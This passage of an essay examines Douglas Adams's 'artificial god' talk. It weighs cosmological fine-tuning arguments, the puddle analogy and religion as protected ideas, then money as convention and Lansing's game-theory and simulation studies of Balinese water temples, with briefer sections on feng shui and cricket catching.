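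The difference is easier to see in terms of likelihoods. Barnes, in *A Reasonable Little Question*, uses the standard rule that evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. For a hypothesis D (design), a hypothesis C (chance) and evidence E,

P(D | E) / P(C | E) = [P(E | D) / P(E | C)] × [P(D) / P(C)].

The puddle will match its hole whether somebody dug the hole or rain wore it away. The probability of a match is 1 in both cases, so the match doesn't change the odds that somebody dug the hole. But suppose a universe suitable for life has a probability of one in ten if there is a creator and one in a million if there is not. With these invented figures, such a universe would be 100,000 times more probable with a creator than without one, which would make it strong evidence for a creator. Somebody who began by thinking a creator ten million times less probable than chance would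 still think it a hundred times less probable, and so would remain an atheist.

Nobody knows how probable life would be with or without a creator. Barnes counts 31 constants whose values current theories do not explain, and he estimates the probability of life as the share of their possible values that would allow it. Critics reply that if a constant could take any value up to infinity, the probability cannot be spread evenly over those values and still add up to 1. Defenders limit the range to values at which current theories still make sense. The probability of life with a creator is even harder to justify, because it depends on what a creator would want.

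A separate objection is that observers can only find themselves where observers can exist, which can explain some real coincidences. In the 1930s the physicist Paul Dirac noticed that two enormous ratios in physics were nearly equal and suspected an undiscovered law. Robert Dicke pointed out in 1961 that one of the ratios involved the age of the universe, which is not a constant. Stars have to make carbon before observers can exist, and most stars will eventually burn out. Observers should therefore expect to find a universe roughly as old as a star's lifetime, which is enough to produce Dirac's coincidence.

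The philosopher Elliott Sober has applied the same reasoning to the constants. Since people exist, they were bound to observe constants that allow life, whether those constants arose by chance or design, so the ratio is 1 again. The usual reply is John Leslie's story of a firing squad. If fifty marksmen all miss, the prisoner could not have observed anything else, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss.

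Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, answers Sober differently. He takes as evidence the discovery that few values of the constants would allow life. Physicists might have discovered the opposite, whereas everybody already knew that the actual values allow it. If chance set the constants, the existence of life would lead us to expect laws under which many values allow life. A designer could produce life even under laws that allow it for only a few values, so finding such strict laws counts in favour of design. This argument works only if a designer had no preference for less strict laws, and critics ask why an all-powerful designer would choose strict ones at all. Fumagalli himself concludes only that fine-tuning needs some explanation other than chance. He does not choose between a designer, an undiscovered law and a multiverse, a vast collection of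 universes with different constants.

The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig replies to Adams's puddle analogy in *Should a Puddle be Surprised it Exists?* (2020). He agrees with Lewis and Barnes that puddles can have any shape, so they are not fine-tuned. He adds, fairly, that the point about observers helps only if there is a multiverse, because only then is there a wide range of universes for observers to find themselves in. His last argument is weaker. He says that a universe without fine-tuning could still contain an observer, a lone brain that forms by accident and hallucinates a world around it, and that nobody can prove they are not such a brain. But anyone who takes this possibility seriously also has to doubt the physics that revealed fine-tuning.

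None of this applies to what Adams said in Cambridge. His early man admires caves, berries and mammoths, and Adams attributed the illusion to people forgetting that they had "evolved into a particular landscape". The puddle is a good analogy for that mistake. It does not explain every way the Earth suits life, because a planet needs liquid water before any life can begin to adapt to it. The point about observers explains why we live on a planet with liquid water, and it requires no speculation, because astronomers have found thousands of other planets and life would naturally arise on a suitable one.

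The wider reading goes back at least to Dawkins, who wrote in a lament within a day of Adams's death that Adams used the puddle to mock the conceit that "the universe must be somehow pre-ordained for us". Adams partly invited this reading, because his puddle talks about "this world" and he concluded that "there isn't an actual god". But the puddle analogy doesn't answer fine-tuning without a multiverse or some other explanation.

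### Protected ideas

A mistake about caves and berries might not have lasted thousands of years unless something protected it. Adams thought that ideas compete as animals do. He described an arms race between the Amazonian manatee and a reed it eats, in which the reed develops more silica and the manatee grows bigger, stronger teeth. (Manatees actually cope with abrasive plants by growing replacement teeth throughout their lives.) In science, people attack every idea and keep the ones that survive. Adams said that religious ideas survive because people agree not to attack them. He compared holiness to a tortoise's shell and to the poison of a fish that other animals avoid.

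Adams caught himself obeying the rule against criticizing religious ideas as he spoke. After mentioning people who will not move a light switch on a Saturday, he began to worry that he might have offended an Orthodox Jew in the audience. He had not worried about offending anyone with his remark about taxes.

Adams was right that many people treat religious beliefs more gently than political ones, but he exaggerated. Theologians have argued with each other for centuries, and Aquinas began his discussion of God's existence with two objections to it. Governments have protected kings and flags from insult just as fiercely. Protecting a religion from criticism doesn't always keep it alive, either. Hardly anyone worships Zeus today, even though the ancient Greeks executed people for impiety.

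Dawkins quoted this passage at length in the first chapter of *The God Delusion* to support his complaint that religion receives undeserved respect. At Adams's memorial service in 2001, he had read out the puddle analogy, the line about the non-working cat and some of the jokes, but nothing from the second half of the talk, where Adams defends useful fictions. People who know the talk only through Dawkins will therefore think it was a simpler attack on religion than it was.

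Adams told the conference that he would like somebody to write an evolutionary history of religion. Several people soon did, and they disagree about whether religion evolved because it was useful. The anthropologists Pascal Boyer and Scott Atran argued in the early 2000s that it is a by-product of mental habits that evolved for other purposes, such as suspecting that somebody is behind a rustle in the bushes. Adams's toolmaker fits this view. The biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Darwin's Cathedral* (2002) that religions spread because they help groups to cooperate. Daniel Dennett came closest to Adams's remarks about shells in *Breaking the Spell* (2006), suggesting that religious ideas can spread whether or not they benefit the people who hold them.

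A later dispute is about whether belief in gods who punish wrongdoing came before or after large societies. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan argued in *Big Gods* (2013) that this belief helped large societies to form, because people behave better when they think somebody is watching. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* that such gods usually appeared after societies had become large. Critics showed that the team had often treated missing records as evidence that a society had no such gods, and the team retracted the paper in 2021. They later published a new analysis that reached a similar conclusion, and the question is still disputed.

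Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler found evidence in 2003 that an idea protected from questioning can be useful. They compared 83 American communes, most of them from the nineteenth century. Religious communes that demanded more of their members, such as giving up alcohol or certain foods, tended to last longer. Secular communes showed no such pattern. Committed people may have chosen the stricter religious communes, but Sosis and Bressler suspected that the holiness of the rules was part of the reason. A sacred rule is much harder to question than a secular one, which members can drop if they don't like the reason for it.

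## Invented things that do real work: money, Balinese temples and feng shui

Although Adams was an atheist, he argued in the second half of his talk against discarding the gods and everything connected with them. His first example was money.

### Money

Adams called money "a completely fictitious entity". He said people can't breed banknotes, stir-fry them or live in them, only exchange them. Money would vanish if people did, though the paper would remain. Yet without money, he said, the whole structure of human cooperation "would implode".

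The philosopher John Searle had given a more careful account three years earlier in *The Construction of Social Reality*. He distinguished brute facts, such as the height of a mountain, from institutional facts, such as who owns it. People create institutional facts by following rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper from the Bank of England (X) counts as five pounds (Y) in Britain (C), and it can buy lunch only because people collectively accept that it has this status. The philosopher Barry Smith objected that most money is now just an entry in a bank's records, with no piece of paper to serve as X. Searle later accepted that people can create a status without attaching it to an object.

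"Convention" would be a better word than "fiction" for something like this. Nobody called Sherlock Holmes ever lived in Baker Street, but a woman with two £20 notes in her purse really has £40. She can also be wrong about how much she has, because one of the notes may be a forgery, and it remains one even if a shopkeeper accepts it.

Money keeps working even when everybody knows that it depends on acceptance, because each person has a good reason to take a note as long as other people will. A worshipper, by contrast, usually believes that her god exists whether or not anyone worships it, and she may well stop making offerings if she comes to think that it exists only because people act as if it did. Adams's example of money therefore shows that people can cooperate through a shared convention, but not that they can keep the benefits of a belief after they stop believing it.

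Adams probably exaggerated the implosion, too. A strike closed most Irish banks for about six months in 1970, and people kept trading with cheques that no bank could clear. Shopkeepers and publicans often knew which customers could be trusted to pay. Money had not vanished, since the Irish still had coins and notes and still counted in pounds. But they quickly replaced much of the system by preserving its most important part, a trusted record of who owed what to whom.

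### Rice and water temples in Bali

Adams took his main example from John Reader's book *Man on Earth*. As he told it, religion governs everything in Bali, and the temple calendar determines the rice harvest. In the 1970s outsiders decided that this was nonsense and gave the farmers pesticides and a new calendar. Harvests rose enormously for two or three years and then plummeted. The Balinese went back to the temple calendar, and "it all worked again absolutely perfectly".

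The anthropologist Stephen Lansing spent decades studying this system. Balinese farmers who share an irrigation source belong to an association called a subak, and neighbouring subaks meet at a water temple to agree on planting and irrigation schedules. Rice needs the most water at the start of the season, so if everybody plants at once there may not be enough. But if neighbours plant at different times, insects and rats can always move to a field where rice is still growing. Pests starve when a large enough area lies fallow at once. In *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (2004), Lansing and Miller put pest losses at around 1% when farmers harvest together and at 50% or more when they crop continually.

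They reduced the problem to a game between two farmers, who each choose one of two planting dates. The upstream farmer gets the water first. If the farmers plant on the same date, the downstream farmer loses a share δ of his crop to lack of water. If they plant on different dates, both lose a share ρ to pests. In each cell of the table, the upstream farmer's harvest is listed first.

| | Downstream plants on date A | Downstream plants on date B |
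|---|---|---|
| **Upstream plants on date A** | 1, 1 − δ | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ |
| **Upstream plants on date B** | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ | 1, 1 − δ |

Suppose δ is 0.3 and ρ is 0.5. The farmers harvest 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 in total if they plant at the same time, but only 1.0 if they plant at different times. If each picks a date at random, their dates will match half the time and their total harvest will average 1.35. Once they share a date, neither has any reason to switch. But dates A and B are equally good, so the farmers need a signal to choose between them, which the temple can supply without forcing anybody to obey.

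The farmers' interests conflict if pests do less damage than drought. With drought losses (δ) at 0.5 and pest losses (ρ) at 0.3, the downstream farmer harvests 0.5 if he plants at the same time as his neighbour and 0.7 if he doesn't, while the upstream farmer still wants to plant together. The upstream farmer can solve this by sharing water. If he gives up 0.2 of his own crop to save 0.2 of his neighbour's, he harvests 0.8 and his neighbour 0.7, so the neighbour no longer gains by choosing another date. Upstream farmers who fear pests therefore have a selfish reason to share water. Lansing surveyed farmers in three pairs of neighbouring subaks and found that those upstream worried more about pests, and those downstream more about water.

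The events of the 1970s were more complicated than in Adams's story. The government, advised by Asian Development Bank consultants, required farmers to grow new high-yielding varieties two or three times a year. By 1977 these varieties covered 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali, and farmers had abandoned the temple schedules. SESYNC, an American environmental research centre, confirms that production rose briefly before it fell. According to Lansing and Miller, one new variety resisted the brown planthopper, an insect, but succumbed to a virus, and its replacement succumbed to a fungus. Harvests fell sharply between 1982 and 1985, and some areas lost almost their entire crop. Farmers pressed for a return to coordinated planting. Officials and consultants resisted, but the government eventually supported the temples.

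The farmers didn't go back to all their old practices. According to Discover's *Raising Rice Right in Indonesia*, most of the rice on Asia's terraces is still the fast-growing kind introduced in the 1970s. Adams also said that "the church" defined everything, but the farmers' representatives set the schedules together at the temples.

A more serious problem is that the government changed the rice, the chemicals and the calendar together, so we can't tell from the failed harvests how much damage came from losing the calendar. Heong explains in *Are planthopper problems caused by a breakdown in ecosystem services?* that planthopper outbreaks happen when something, such as too much fertilizer or pesticide, disrupts the insects' natural enemies. Adams blamed a disturbed balance between predators and pests, which is closer to Heong's explanation than to Lansing's.

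The anthropologist Andrew Vayda accused Lansing of confirmation bias for neglecting such alternatives. He argued that the two main insect pests had been much less of a threat before the new farming methods arrived. Roth's *The Balinese Subak* cites D. J. Falvo's related criticism that Lansing had credited the old system with pest control in retrospect. Mark Poffenberger and Mary Zurbuchen, who studied Balinese farming in the 1970s, had even reported that farmers traditionally kept insects down by staggering their planting.

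Lansing replied in 2012 that his surveys in the 1990s had found fewer pests of every kind where subaks left their fields fallow together. He also cited old reports of rats and mice in the rice. Hauser-Schäublin objected in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet’s paper* (2012) that this did not answer Vayda, who had been talking about insects. Research in Java suggests that planting together controls pests well across areas of 10 to 100 hectares but poorly across thousands, because predators then recover too late. Coordination probably reduces pests at the right scale, but it is much less certain that it was the main protection for Balinese rice in earlier centuries.

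### Growing a schedule without a temple

Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer also built a computer model of 172 subaks along two rivers, starting with random schedules. At the end of each simulated year, every subak copied whichever of its four closest neighbours had the best harvest, if that harvest was better than its own. Lansing and Miller report that within ten years the schedules settled into patterns like those of the real temple system. "It is almost impossible not to grow a water temple system", Lansing told the Santa Fe Institute (2012). But the model produced a pattern of planting dates and had no temples in it.

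Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*, simplified the model further. They put 10,000 farmers on a grid, gave them four possible schedules and calculated each harvest as

H = 5 − a / (0.1 + f_p) − b·f_w,

where f_p is the share of nearby farmers on the same schedule, f_w is the share of all farmers on it, and a and b set the severity of pests and water shortage. In one run a was 0.5 and b was 9.6. A farmer out of step with all his neighbours would then lose 5 to pests, and one in step with all of them only 0.45. Water shortage would cost him 2.4 if a quarter of the region shared his schedule, but 9.6 if everybody did. Farmers therefore do best by planting with their neighbours but not with the whole region. When they copied their most successful neighbour, patches of shared schedules formed, and the sizes of the patches closely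 matched satellite images of Balinese terraces. The match appeared only in a narrow range where pests and water shortage were about equally important.

Other researchers found that the original model's results depended on its assumptions. Janssen and Anderies (2006), in *Stylized Models to Analyze Robustness of Irrigation Systems*, gave pests more routes between subaks. Copying then led too many subaks to plant at once, and harvests fell for lack of water. Subaks that checked water and pests every month coped better. Janssen and Anderies warned that the earlier success "might be an artifact of the particular ecological system". Janssen (2007), in *Coordination in irrigation systems*, also found that the result depends on how pests behave and how farmers make decisions.

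Historians have found planners in Bali, although a model can show that a schedule could arise without one. In *Dams and Dynasty, and the Colonial Transformation of Balinese Irrigation Management*, Schulte Nordholt (2010) argued that large-scale irrigation before colonial rule depended largely on royal dynasties. In *Land Donations and the Gift of Water*, Hauser-Schäublin (2011) used palm-leaf manuscripts to show that the Batur Temple, at the top of the ritual water system, was a major landowner with ties to ruling houses. When upstream and downstream subaks quarrelled, they often asked the king to step in, and he wrote a schedule for them.

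### A god or only a calendar?

If a king could write the schedule, perhaps the farmers needed only a calendar. In the two-farmer game, a printed timetable would work as well as a goddess. The failures of the 1980s don't count against this, because the government had told farmers to plant as often as they could rather than on a sensible schedule.

Balinese migrants on the island of Sulawesi provide a better test. Roth studied a village whose settlers founded subaks, mainly to organise rituals, about ten years before irrigation water arrived. When the water came, officials separated "management" from "religion" and barred the subaks from managing the water. The government now decides when the canals open, but the subaks still set the date for transplanting rice and punish anyone who transplants before the ritual. The date's sacredness is evidently not enough to make everyone follow it, because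 some farmers who bought fields among non-Balinese neighbours reject it. They need to plant when those neighbours do, partly because a field that is out of step is more exposed to pests. Some subak leaders said they could not enforce the date properly because they no longer controlled the water.

Ritual may still help people keep an agreement. Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside (2017), in *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*, point out that upstream farmers are often tempted to take extra water. Subaks can fine offenders, cut off their supply or expel them. Shared rituals, which take households a lot of time and money, may build solidarity and reduce the need for such punishments, much as sacred rules seem to have helped religious communes. But historical records are limited, so Brooks and colleagues had to rely partly on hypothetical scenarios to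 explain how the rituals spread. There is much better evidence that Balinese farmers benefit from a shared calendar than that they need a god to keep to it.

### Dragons and cricket balls

Adams admitted he knew almost nothing about feng shui, the Chinese practice of arranging buildings and their surroundings to bring good fortune. He had heard that it involved imagining how a dragon would move through a house. He thought the theory must be nonsense because dragons don't exist, but he wondered whether the method might still work. An architect has to balance light, angles and the way people move, and cannot put everything relevant into words. But anyone can picture a dragon getting stuck in a corridor or knocking over a vase with its tail, and a house that suits the dragon might also suit people.

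In traditional feng shui, "dragon" often refers to a ridge of hills, so Adams's version is better read as a thought experiment, which is what he called it. It is plausible. Software designers do something similar when they invent a typical user, with a name and a job, and ask what she would do next. This works even though they know she doesn't exist. The dragon is therefore a safer example for Adams than a god, because nobody has to believe in it. But a designer would probably learn more about the stairs by imagining a grandmother with a walking frame.

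Adams compared this with catching a cricket ball. Calculating the ball's path would take about a week, but most people can just put out a hand and catch it. He thought the mind performs "complex integrations" unconsciously.

Research on fielders supports half of this. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that they could manage without calculating the path at all. If α is the angle at which a fielder looks up at the ball, and he is standing where it will land, then without air resistance

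tan α = g·t / (2u),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, t is the time since the hit and u is the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent rises at a constant rate. If it speeds up, the ball will land behind him and he should run back. If it slows down, he should run forward. In the 1990s Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed fielders and found that they ran in a way that kept the rate nearly constant. These studies concern high balls that people have to run for, so a gentle toss may work differently.

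McLeod, Dienes and Nick Reed later asked people how their gaze moves during a catch. Many could not say, and some confidently described a pattern that would have made them miss. So Adams was right that people can do things they cannot explain. But the skill seems to be a simple rule that fielders learn by missing many catches. An architect who designs a house by imagining a dragon living in it gets much less practice and may never hear from the people who live there.

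### What "artificial god" means

Adams's artificial god is something people invent to fill the place of a creator who never existed. They "behave as if there was one", and things happen that otherwise wouldn't. The Goddess of the Lake, in whose name Balinese farmers share water, fits this description well. Money fits less well, because nobody ever thought it made the world. Adams seems to have used "artificial god" for both gods and other shared inventions, and his claim is more convincing for the other inventions.

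People who build simulated worlds often use the word "god" differently. Kelly (1999), in *Nerd theology*, quotes a biologist working on digital organisms who said, "When I play god I can crank up the global mutation rate." Kelly, a Christian and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, explains that "god" is a technical term here: "If there are worlds made, there must be a god." Some of these gods interfere constantly, while others set the starting conditions and then just watch. Kelly also imagines that people will one day create robots with free will, and that these robots will make worlds of their own.

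Kelly's god exists before its world and would still exist if somebody switched the computer off, while Adams's god comes after the people who made it and would disappear with them. Tierra had a god in Kelly's sense, since Ray wrote its first organism and set its mutation rate. If one of its programs could have asked who made its world, the correct answer would have been Ray.

The "precise parallel" that Adams drew between digital life and human institutions is loose, though it rests on a real likeness. The parasites in Tierra and the patches of rice in Lansing's models both came from many local interactions, without anyone planning the whole. But a banknote is worthless if nobody accepts it, whereas Tierra's parasites did not depend on any program believing in them. People can also discuss their institutions and change them on purpose, as Balinese kings and Indonesian officials did.

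It also leaves open whether an institution's useful effects explain why people keep it. In Lansing's models, pests decline as a side effect of farmers copying their neighbours. Pest control is a function of the schedule only if it helps explain why farmers keep the schedule. Similarly, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump. Farmers demanded their old schedules back after the failed harvests, which is good evidence for such a function in the 1980s. Vayda's and Falvo's doubts still apply to earlier centuries.

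Adams said that money has "a powerful shaping effect on the world", but he never argued that money or a temple wants anything. Janssen and Anderies compare an irrigation society to an aircraft's autopilot, which takes measurements and makes corrections to reach a target. In Bali, however, the target comes from the farmers, who want a good harvest.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that some groups have aims of their own. Suppose three farmers agree to plant early if there is enough water and there are few pests, and not otherwise. The first thinks both conditions hold, the second thinks there is enough water but too many pests, and the third thinks there are few pests but too little water. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one, and the rule commits the group to planting early even though two of the three farmers oppose it. A subak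 could in principle make decisions this way, but money has no procedure for deciding anything.
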